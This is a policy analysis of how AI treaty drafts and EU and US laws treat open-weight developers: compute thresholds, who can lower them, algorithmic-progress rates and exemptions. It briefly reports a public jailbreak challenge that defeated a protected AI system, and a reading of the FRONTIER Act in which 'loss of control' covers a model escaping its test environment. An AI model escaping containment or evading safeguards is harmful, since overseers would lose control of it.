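MAGIC could concentrate power even more than the present market does. Howard's objection to interfaces applies to MAGIC, because people inside the laboratory would have the full models while everyone else received selected results. Today a researcher who distrusts one company's claims can test a rival's model or a recent open one. With a single laboratory, there would be no rival of similar strength, and its own scientists could go to prison for disclosing too much. A government that gained control of MAGIC would control the most capable AI in the world.

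Scher and colleagues propose several safeguards to deter countries from leaving the agreement, and these could also make a shared facility harder to seize. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's clusters. New chips could require regular approval from several countries to keep working, or important data centres could be located in third countries. These measures would restrain a government that tried to take over a shared facility, but they would also let more governments interrupt its users' work.

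Several national computing pools would answer the objection better than one international laboratory. A group that NAIRR turned down could apply in Europe, and researchers in one country could check results from another. Under the MIRI draft, this would help less with medium-sized training runs, because the same two powers would have to approve them wherever they took place. It would still help considerably with smaller runs and research on existing models.

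Negotiators could also replace the promise to share with a fixed allocation, reserving part of every large declared data centre for outside researchers and small developers. Five per cent of a 100,000-chip facility is 5,000 chips, more than the whole NAIRR pilot had at launch. If those chips were H100s running at Ai2's efficiency, they could complete nearly 50 training runs of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a year, or almost 5,000 of 10<sup>22</sup>. The clause would have to set eligibility rules and a deadline for decisions, and let refused applicants appeal to someone other than the data centre's owner. It would also need to guarantee that users could take away and publish the weights of any model they lawfully trained, because otherwise the host could keep them.

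## How the exemptions can shrink or end

An exemption protects open-source developers only while officials leave its limits unchanged. Under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, officials can change the three most important limits: the 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP threshold below which training needs no approval, the sixteen-chip limit on unmonitored clusters, and the boundary of restricted research. The only specific change the drafters foresee is lowering the chip limit from sixteen to eight.

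### Who can change the limits

The coalition's technical body normally proposes changes through its Director-General, and either member of the Executive Council (initially the United States and China) can veto them. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can act alone under Article III and immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the research boundaries. The change lapses after thirty days unless both members approve it.

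In practice this is a power to tighten the rules. The draft also allows officials to loosen them, but it is hard to imagine a security risk that they could avert only by letting people train larger models without approval. The draft doesn't define a security risk or require the Director-General to publish any evidence. It also doesn't rule out a second, slightly different emergency change on the day the first one lapses.

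Thirty days is long enough to disrupt a project. Under Article IV, a state that discovers a training run above the thresholds must halt the run until the technical body allows it to resume. The article makes no exception for runs that were lawful when they began.

A lower cluster limit would affect people who had already bought their chips. Someone with two eight-chip servers in one building would immediately be over an eight-chip limit. Moving one server elsewhere might not help, because Article V forbids splitting clusters to avoid the limit. States get 120 days to move clusters into declared facilities when the agreement takes effect, but the draft provides no such period if the limit is lowered later. If officials also halved the memory limit, to 640 gigabytes, DeepSeek-V4 would no longer fit in an unmonitored cluster even when compressed to four bits per parameter. Better methods of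 training one model across many small clusters could also lead governments to lower the cluster limit (Barnett, 2026, *The Closing Window*).

Only the United States and China need to consent to permanent changes. Under Article XIV, other members may recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years, but they have no vote. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can block an amendment by voting against it. Switzerland, whose universities trained the open model Apertus, would have to accept whatever threshold the United States and China agreed on, or withdraw on twelve months' notice and surrender its larger clusters.

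Because both powers must agree, either can stop a hasty cut from becoming permanent, or stop a cut from being reversed. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength because it protects the limits from short-term pressure to relax them.

The growing number of frontier models also creates some pressure to raise thresholds. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and warns that a fixed threshold could overload officials and burden more developers every year. ControlAI's licences start at that level, so its regulators would have a reason to raise it. As computing gets cheaper, the MIRI draft's inspectors would have the same problem just above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but they could reduce their workload only if both powers agreed to leave more runs unexamined.

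### How fast the free limit would fall

Better algorithms would give officials a reason to cut the limits even if nobody abused them. Suppose officials wanted exempt models never to become more capable than those that 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP could produce when the agreement took effect. At the threefold yearly progress that Scher and colleagues assume, officials would have to set the limit after t years at

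10<sup>22</sup> ÷ 3<sup>t</sup> FLOP

Five years of this would cut the limit 243-fold, to about 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP. One H100 could reach that limit in eleven and a half hours at the speed the drafters assume. Training even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, took about three times that much computation by the usual formula. A hobbyist could still fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens without exceeding the limit.

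The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. The 8.4-month doubling time that Kembery cites equals about 2.7 times a year, which would cut the limit 141-fold over five years. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports an estimate of 3.2 times a year, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8, based on the price of running open-weight models, corrected for cheaper hardware. Over five years, the low end of that interval would cut the limit ninefold and the high end 14,000-fold.

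Other recent estimates vary even more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates about 2.1 times a year from tests of individual innovations. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many tests into one scale of capability, and its main method gives a sixfold fall each year, according to Epoch AI's newsletter article *The least understood driver of AI progress*. That article's own guess is about tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gets its headline figure of 60 by subjectively weighting levels of capability. The median across those levels is 16, and the paper expects about 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

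The table repeats the calculation at several of these rates. The last column applies the same reasoning to hardware, starting from the limit of sixteen chips, which together are as fast as nearly fifty RTX 4090 gaming cards.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Source of the rate | Free limit after five years (FLOP) | Time to reach it on one H100 | Years until one gaming card could do the work of today's sixteen H100s |
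|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 2.9 days | 5.2 |
| 3× | Scher and colleagues | 4.1 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 11.5 hours | 3.5 |
| 6× | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 1.3 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 22 minutes | 2.2 |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 10<sup>17</sup> | 1.7 minutes | 1.7 |
| 20× | MIRI | 3.1 × 10<sup>15</sup> | 3 seconds | 1.3 |

The fastest rates probably can't last five years, so the bottom rows shouldn't be read as forecasts. It is hard to believe that one chip could ever train a model in three seconds that is as good as one that now takes sixteen chips a week to train. The rates also rest on limited data, because developers often keep their training compute secret and some trend lines are based on a handful of models. Epoch AI points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth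 of the compute, which taken literally would mean a fivefold gain every month.

Small training runs may also benefit less than large ones from algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. The paper attributes 88% of the overall gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to changes that help more as training runs get bigger. If that is right, officials who cut the free limit at the rate of progress seen in large models would be stricter than they needed to be. But the experiments went no higher than 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10<sup>23</sup>.

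The drafters restrict research so that officials won't have to make cuts on this scale. If the restrictions slowed algorithmic progress to 1.5 times a year, the free limit would fall less than eightfold in five years, to about 1.3 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Developers who rely on the exemption therefore have some reason to want the restrictions to work, even though they may resent them. Barnett, who works at MIRI, thinks governments would probably need such restrictions to hold AI back for more than a few months. He also considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. If officials cut a threshold because of a published training method, they would have no technical reason to raise it again, since nobody can withdraw the method.

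The 243-fold cut also depends on how cautious officials are. If they let exempt models gradually become as capable as the largest models the draft would initially allow under inspection, the exemption limit could stay at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP for just over four years at the threefold rate, or two years at the tenfold rate. After five years at the threefold rate, it would be 4.1 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP, a hundred times higher than under the stricter rule. The drafters have reason to want a margin, because nobody inspects exempt runs. But the draft doesn't specify which rule officials should follow, and their choice would determine whether most small research models stayed exempt.

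### Computation at the time of use

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to what a model can do, because developers have learned to improve performance by having models compute for longer before they answer. Sara Hooker criticised compute thresholds in July 2024, before OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length. A few months after o1 appeared, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws tied to the scale of pre-training would miss gains from longer reasoning. His legal point holds because models now improve through both more training compute and longer reasoning, but his suggestion that growth in pre-training might be ending was premature. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year.

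In an example from *Beyond Training* (2026), a model that answers in one pass would need 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training, Grok-3's scale, to reach a certain capability. A model that reasons for longer or makes many attempts might need only 10<sup>24</sup>, the MIRI draft's ceiling. The numbers are illustrative, and extra computation when the model is used has diminishing returns. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) expresses doubt that a model of GPT-4's level could make good use of 100,000 times its usual computation, though it shows a case where performance was still rising after a 10,000-fold increase.

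The MIRI exemption does not account for any of this. Someone who trains a model with 9 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP needs no permission, and can then run it for as long as they like. The cluster limit gives some indirect control. Barnett notes that if dangerous results need a lot of computation, people may be able to get them only on large clusters, which inspectors already monitor. But that monitoring is mainly meant to distinguish training from ordinary use, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two may become harder to tell apart.

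Open-source developers could lose part of their exemption because of what other people do with finished models. The technical body's tests under Article XIII also help it decide whether to revise the thresholds. Scher and colleagues want it to watch for discoveries too, such as a new way of prompting that makes an old model much better at a critical task. If someone published one, officials couldn't recall the models that people had already downloaded, but they could cut the amount of training allowed without approval.

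Negotiators could try to count run-time computation toward the threshold. Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance explains that this would be difficult because a model could be over or under the limit depending on how someone used it, and the publisher of open weights can't measure that use.

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a LawAI article, recommends using a threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, with a mechanism for updating it. The MIRI draft's middle band works roughly like this, since inspectors examine each run. Nobody examines runs below 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so officials who become worried about small models have no milder option than lowering the threshold. Negotiators could add a milder option by requiring developers in the affected range to register their runs but letting them start without approval.

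### How the limits could be lifted

The MIRI draft has unlimited duration, and none of its articles states when the limits should rise. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions only in their commentary. These include a successful record in alignment research, a monitored international project, an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work, and strong controls on misuse and proliferation. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. The proliferation condition is a problem for open-source developers, because controls on proliferation could well include controls on publishing weights.

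Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys arms-control and environmental treaties and finds that none specifies criteria for ending the treaty entirely; they mainly set out what happens when one member wants to leave. Finke compares possible conditions for relaxing an AI treaty by how well they track the real risk, how easily states could verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve and whether they have a precedent. A fixed date is easy to verify but is a poor guide to risk. Progress in safety research and in preparing society for AI tracks risk much better, though states would find it harder to verify.

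In one of Finke's examples, a treaty that relied on an early test result would have relaxed its limits too soon. Researchers paid testers to try to get harmful answers out of a protected AI system, and after about 3,000 hours no tester had succeeded on all ten test questions. When the researchers then opened a challenge to the public, several people found methods within five days that worked on every question.

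Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the compute limit. If the members couldn't agree on them, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could leave after extraordinary events with four months' notice, about the shortest time in which a frontier data centre has been built. The idea comes from the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed its members to research and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later, whereas Finke would impose the limits first.

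The five-year term would help open-source developers because the limits would end unless governments agreed to continue them, whereas under the MIRI draft they continue until both powers agree to lift them. Finke concedes that with an end date, AI companies could spend the last years preparing to expand, and anyone who wanted to influence the decision would know when to apply pressure.

Finke's proposal deals with the ceiling on the largest training runs, and small groups might gain little from raising it. If the ceiling rose tenfold but the approval threshold stayed at 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, Ai2 could train bigger models, while EleutherAI would still need two inspectors' approval to train its largest Pythia model again.

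### Appeals, floors and expiry dates

The MIRI draft has few safeguards against later tightening. Article XI lets a state raise concerns about how the agreement works, but a developer can't challenge a threshold. Researchers can ask the technical body to change the boundary of restricted research, but they have no similar right over the training limits. The thirty-day rule for emergency changes is the only expiry rule, and the conferences held every three years can only review the agreement. The other texts don't offer more protection. Miotti expects the treaty's thresholds to fall, and Scholefield and colleagues set no number and leave the threshold to the safety institutes.

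A right of appeal would help against careless or politically motivated cuts. An independent panel could make the Director-General show that exempt models had become more dangerous, and could overturn a cut based on a doubtful estimate of progress. Such mistakes are quite likely because the estimates differ so much. The panel would have to hear some evidence in private, because it might reveal the dangerous method itself. An appeal wouldn't help developers when a cut was justified, and many cuts will be justified if algorithms keep improving.

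A permanent floor, below which officials could never cut the exemption, would fully answer the objection, but the drafters could hardly accept one. After about eight years at the threefold rate, or four at the tenfold rate, exempt runs under a floor of 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP would match what took 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP at the start, and they would keep improving.

A temporary floor is more realistic. Negotiators could promise not to cut the free limit below 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP before the first review conference, three years after the agreement takes effect. Even if algorithms improved tenfold a year, a run of that size would by then only match the largest run the draft allowed under inspection on its first day. At MIRI's twentyfold rate, it would match a run eight times as large, so the promise carries some risk. The promise would protect nearly all hobbyist fine-tuning and many small research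 models for about as long as a research project lasts.

Giving each cut an expiry date would require the fewest new procedures. Each permanent cut could lapse after, say, two years unless both powers renewed it, which would extend the principle of the thirty-day rule. Either power could then end an outdated cut alone, which the present draft does not allow. The drafters would probably object that a government might let a necessary cut lapse to please its own companies.

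People who own hardware would need other protections, such as time to comply and compensation. In discussing the first round of moving chips into monitored facilities, Scher and colleagues note that the US government must pay for private property it takes for public use. Someone whose lawful cluster became unlawful a few years later would have at least as good a claim to compensation.

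## Open-source exemptions in national and EU law

Legislators have already tried several of the clauses that treaty drafters propose, and open-source developers have had time to respond. The EU's AI Act exempts some open models from some duties. California legislators spent months amending SB 1047 to protect people who publish or adapt model weights, but the governor vetoed it. A year later the state adopted a milder law that has almost no provisions specific to open models and met much less resistance. Members of Congress are now proposing stricter rules for the companies that law covers.

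### What the EU exempts

The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act, in April 2021, had no open-source exemption. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to exempt open-source components but not foundation models, the large general models on which others build. A few weeks later, Hugging Face and its co-signatories asked for proportionate duties. That autumn France, Germany and Italy pressed for lighter rules on foundation models, as did Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights. The final Act, adopted in 2024, includes a partial open-source exemption in Article 53.

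Under the EU AI Act, anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market has four basic duties: keep technical documentation for the authorities, give documentation to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data. The open-source exemption removes the two documentation duties and the requirement that developers outside the EU appoint a representative there. To qualify, a developer must release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to release the training data itself, so what the Act calls open source is closer to "open-weight".

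This benefit is modest because open developers have usually published most of the documentation already. The remaining duties are harder for companies like Meta and DeepSeek, which don't disclose their training data, than for a group like Ai2, which does. The Swiss team behind Apertus built its model with the Act's transparency duties in mind, which suggests that publicly funded groups can comply.

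Models with "systemic risk" lose the exemption entirely. The Act presumes such risk when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, including computation used to write synthetic training text, as Aguirre proposes. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks and can argue that the model is not dangerous. Unless that argument succeeds, the developer must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The twelve open models compared earlier are all below the threshold, but Meta's larger Llama 3.1 405B, which was not among them, used almost four times the threshold amount.

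The duty to prevent theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download. The EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025 to help companies show compliance, requires signatories to secure a model only until they publish its weights. They need not secure a closed model if a model with published weights is more capable.

### The Commission's guidelines

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, two weeks after the Commission issued guidelines on them. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose only if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP and it can generate text, speech, images or video. The providers of both Pythia models and Llama 3.2 1B therefore have no duties for them under this part of the Act, although two of the three models would need an inspector's approval under the MIRI draft.

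The guidelines also protect people who adapt models. Fine-tuners take on a provider's duties only if they use more than a third as much computation as the original training run, and then only for their own changes. Google trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on 8 trillion tokens, using about 4.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. AI Singapore could have used thirteen times as much computation as it did on its Southeast Asian version before reaching the limit.

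The Commission was stricter on licences. A developer loses the exemption by allowing only research or non-commercial use, or by restricting companies with many users. Meta's Llama licence requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission, so even the smallest Llama models don't qualify. Charging for access also ends the exemption. That could affect a small developer who hoped to fund an open model by selling it, though posting a model on a public site like Hugging Face doesn't count as a sale.

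Among companies that release open models, Mistral signed the code of practice, but Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. The researchers Andreas Liesenfeld and Mark Dingemanse, who surveyed more than 45 generative AI systems in 2024, warned instead that the exemption would reward "open-washing", in which companies call a model open while withholding information about how they made it. The licence rules answer part of that criticism, but a company that uses a permissive licence can still keep its data secret.

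The exemption is also less stable than its wording suggests. The Commission can raise or lower the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that Parliament or the member states can block. It can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, so DeepSeek-V3, at a third of the threshold, could lose its exemption without any change to the model or the law. For the first year the Commission could do little more than ask companies to cooperate, because the Act delayed its power to fine them until August 2026.

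### California's failed bill

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to write a safety plan and keep the ability to shut their models down. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

The bill's original text also covered smaller models that performed as well as one trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, so it would have applied to more and more developers as algorithms improved. Amendments replaced that performance test with a cost threshold, so a model had to exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have covered no open model then available, since Llama 3.1 405B used about two-fifths of that computation.

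Two other amendments dealt directly with open weights. The shutdown duty would apply only to copies the developer controlled, so developers would not have to disable copies on other people's computers. Fine-tuners would become responsible for a model only if they used at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and spent more than $10 million. At the chip prices used earlier, a run of that size would cost between $17 million and $54 million. The bill also gave the open-source community a seat on a new supervisory board and included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

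The amendment on fine-tuning spared hobbyists but made it riskier to publish open weights for them to modify. Below the new threshold, the original developer was responsible for modified models and had to take reasonable care that other people's versions wouldn't cause critical harm, even though a publisher of open weights can't supervise those versions.

Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill largely for this reason. In early August 2024, Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI wrote jointly to Wiener with their own concerns about the bill's effect on open source. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued the same month that its "kill switch" would make developers afraid to build on open models. Her criticism was out of date, because legislators had already limited the switch to copies under the developer's control. But the objection about modified versions was sound, and the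 sponsors never resolved it.

A last round of amendments in mid-August narrowed the state's power to sue before any harm had occurred. Afterwards Anthropic, which does not publish its models' weights, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Meta and Andreessen Horowitz, the main defenders of open models, still opposed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, when smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He did not cite open source among his reasons, so the veto is weak evidence that open-source exemptions fail. If anything, his argument was a reason to cover smaller models, which would have hurt open developers more.

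### Reports in place of release conditions

Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a study of what California should do next. Their report, published in June 2025, recommended transparency, and Wiener built SB 53 around it. Newsom signed that bill in September 2025. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry, dropping safety and liability provisions.

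Those provisions had worried open developers most. Under SB 53, the developer of a model above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP can release the weights after publishing a report on the model. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework. These companies have to secure only their unreleased weights, and the law doesn't require anyone to be able to shut a model down. It has no general open-source exemption, but it imposes few requirements on open developers.

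New York took a stricter approach at first. The table compares SB 1047 and SB 53 with the RAISE Act as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | Above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and $100 million, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million |
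| Further test for the main duties | None | Annual revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent in total on training such models |
| Condition for release | No unreasonable risk of critical harm | A published report | No unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Outcome | Vetoed in 2024 | In force since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025 after a deal to rewrite it |

The clause on distillation would have mattered to open developers, who often train small models on the output of large ones, but the spending test would still have exempted most of them. Unlike the MIRI draft, RAISE also exempted accredited universities doing academic research.

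Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53. The agreed version, which takes effect in January 2027, drops the ban on risky releases and replaces the spending test with SB 53's revenue test. Within about eighteen months, both states had dropped the idea of requiring developers to prove a model safe enough to release. Open developers benefited, as did OpenAI and Google, which had also lobbied for lighter rules.

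### The FRONTIER Act and its thresholds

Federal legislators began by copying the state laws. According to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act would have covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. SB 53 and RAISE use revenue only to identify the large developers that have extra duties. Under the federal draft, a new company without customers would have had no duties, however large its model.

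In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. One of its co-sponsors, Scott Franklin, promised that it would apply only to "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sets three levels of duty for developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP:

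| Developer's revenue and AI spending over three years | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any | Publish a report before releasing a model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | Publish a safety framework, register with the government, hire an outside auditor every year |
| More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Have a licensed outside organisation assess whether the company's precautions are adequate |

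The bill does not exempt open weights from these duties, though its sponsors clearly had open models in mind. It counts letting others copy and modify a model as deploying it, and lists publishing weights as an example of a substantial modification. A company that already sold access to a model would therefore have to publish a new report before releasing the weights, if the release required a new assessment of catastrophic risk. As in California, companies must protect only weights they haven't published.

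Some of the bill's wording could still cause trouble. The bill doesn't define "loss of control" of a model, which it counts as a critical safety incident. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that this trigger requires no actual harm, and interprets it as covering any model that breaks out of its testing environment. A hostile official might argue that someone who publishes weights has also lost control of them. The bill also lacks SB 1047's explicit rule for fine-tuners. A sensible reading would not cover a person who spends an afternoon adapting someone else's frontier model, but fines of up to $1 million per violation, counted daily, are a good reason to state this explicitly.

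In practice, the threshold protects open developers better than any exemption in the bill. Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model, would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, more than four times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen3. It is very probably outside the bill, as is every smaller open model. A law against catastrophic risk would therefore not cover the open models with the strongest hacking skills.

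In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who hadn't yet read the bill, relayed the first analysis he had seen, from someone who had asked Anthropic's Fable model about the bill. The analysis concluded that the bill "does not kill open source" but was awful because the regulator could move the thresholds.

The criticism is only half right about the July text. Section 3(f) lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but not lower them. An increase releases developers from duties and takes effect at least 180 days after publication. If better algorithms made smaller models dangerous, Congress would have to pass a new law to cover them. Short of a permanent exemption, few rules would favour open developers more.

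The regulator could still burden developers in other ways. The Under Secretary would decide which changes count as substantial and set minimum requirements for safety frameworks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes a further power, which would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. Such an order could block a planned release of open weights but would not affect copies already downloaded.

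Mowshowitz replies to critics that no law can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any open model, whatever officials decide. He is right about an absolute guarantee, but legislators can limit what officials may do, as Section 3(f) does. Critics who worry about moving thresholds have reason to read that clause closely and defend it, since a committee could easily change "increase" to "adjust".

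### An exemption that critics may not trust

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced soon after the FRONTIER Act, is even more lenient toward open models. It would require large companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers in an emergency. As Mowshowitz describes it, the duty applies only to models that a company hosts, so downloaded weights are exempt. He expects open-source advocates to worry that Congress will later remove this exemption, because publishers of open weights would then be unable to comply. He thinks the bill wouldn't change much, since a government that wanted to ban open weights already has other tools.

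The administration had just given developers reason to take that possibility seriously. In July, most of the AI industry signed an open letter organised by Nvidia against possible federal limits on open-weight models. Masnick (2026), in *ai safety*, reports that OpenAI and Google signed days after its release and that Anthropic did not sign. The letter responded to talk of banning Chinese models, so it is not evidence about the FRONTIER Act, but it helps explain why even a narrow bill raised suspicion about what a regulator might do next.

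The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published in October, proposes a legal safe harbour for open weights to compete with Chinese developers. This would protect publication directly, unlike a compute threshold, which protects it only while models stay below the threshold.

### Stricter bills at the end of 2026

By December the federal debate had moved towards government control over releases. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Unlike the July FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden stronger state laws on some subjects, none of the three would override them.

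Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding, with no binding federal safety standards. She released a summary on 19 November and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte, who sponsored the July bill with four others, has not formally joined the new version. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists the July bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor.

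Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, in a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, with independent organisations doing the testing. The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, who published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and let officials limit how fast a model's capabilities grow.

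Hashim and colleagues don't mention an open-weight exemption in any of the three. Without one, approval before release and the audits that Scholefield and colleagues propose would burden open models more than closed ones, because nobody can recall published weights. A cautious official could approve a model for sale through an API but refuse permission to publish its weights.

The SAFE draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its sponsors will have to decide whether that liability continues after someone else retrains the model. SB 1047's history suggests that open-source developers would fight hardest over this point and exempting small fine-tuners wouldn't settle the dispute.

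An older Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, explicitly covers open release. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed it in 2025. It would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Making a model open source counts as deploying it, so a developer who skipped the tests could not publish the weights. The department would need Congress's approval to change the definition of a covered system, so elected legislators would control any tightening of the limits, as many open-source developers would want.

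### Borrowing these clauses for a treaty

Publishers of open weights cannot meet ControlAI's requirement for a shutdown procedure or Aguirre's for a kill switch. Treaty drafters could make both possible to meet by limiting them to copies under the developer's control, as SB 1047 does. Regulators would then be unable to stop a dangerous model once it was published, so this limit suits only models they would allow to circulate permanently.

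The EU's one-third rule for fine-tuners wouldn't work in the MIRI draft, because its threshold grows with the computation used to train the original model. A third of Llama 3.1 405B's training computation is about 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, thirteen times the draft's limit for training an entire new model. Scher and colleagues also couldn't accept a rule that thresholds may only rise, because they expect algorithms to keep improving.

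These laws are a poorer guide to life under a treaty. Under EU and Californian law, crossing a compute threshold means more work for the developer. In the EU, a developer above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has to test the model and write reports, and can then publish it. The MIRI draft would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, so an exemption that only reduces paperwork would not help developers above that limit. Apertus, which is legal and partly exempt in the EU, would be unlawful to train.

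National laws are also easier to change or escape than a treaty. California's legislators abandoned one approach and adopted another within about a year, and an ordinary vote could repeal any of these laws. Meta has avoided some European obligations by excluding EU residents from the licence for its multimodal Llama models. A treaty that every major country had joined would leave developers no market to withdraw to, and the MIRI draft stays in force until the United States and China both agree to end it. Developers who tolerate a clumsy national law because they expect to fix it next year would have less reason to accept the same wording in a treaty.

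The political record is more useful, but it is short. The American laws that passed have no release conditions and no liability for what strangers do with a model, while Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included both. It is unclear whether open-source opposition made the difference, because the laws that passed were also easier on closed companies and Newsom gave other reasons for his veto. It is fairly clear, though, that raising a threshold in SB 1047 didn't win over developers who feared being held responsible for other people's changes. Treaty negotiators probably wouldn't win them over either if they only raised the size limit for exempt training runs.

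## How open-source critics have answered the drafts

Open-source developers fought over individual clauses of SB 1047, but they have barely responded to the draft treaties, and nobody who builds or campaigns for open models seems to have answered one clause by clause. Hugging Face, EleutherAI, Mozilla and Ai2 have all taken part in debates on AI policy, yet none of them appears to have published a reply to the MIRI draft, the treaty in If Anyone Builds It or A Narrow Path. The same seems true of Yann LeCun, probably the best-known scientist to defend open models, and of Nathan Lambert, who has worked on Ai2's models and writes the newsletter Interconnects.

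The Future of Life Institute's Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, gave critics even less to answer because it has no clauses on compute, weights or research. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers can do it safely and the public strongly supports it.

The drafters did ask for criticism. Scher and colleagues invited readers to engage with the details and help improve them, and the 2023 announcement of Miotti's treaty included a request for follow-up work to strengthen it. But critics probably have more urgent threats to write about than a treaty that no government has adopted. In July 2026, Lambert (2026), in *6 months to live for open models*, called the threat of American restrictions the most serious test yet of open-source AI, and planned to write far more about policy than usual until it passed. Earlier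 waves of hostility had worried him less because the government had not yet acted against comparable closed models.

### Comments on the MIRI draft

Most readers who commented under the MIRI draft's announcement in November 2025 came from the AI safety community. Few of them discussed open models, but some commented on clauses that matter to open-source developers.

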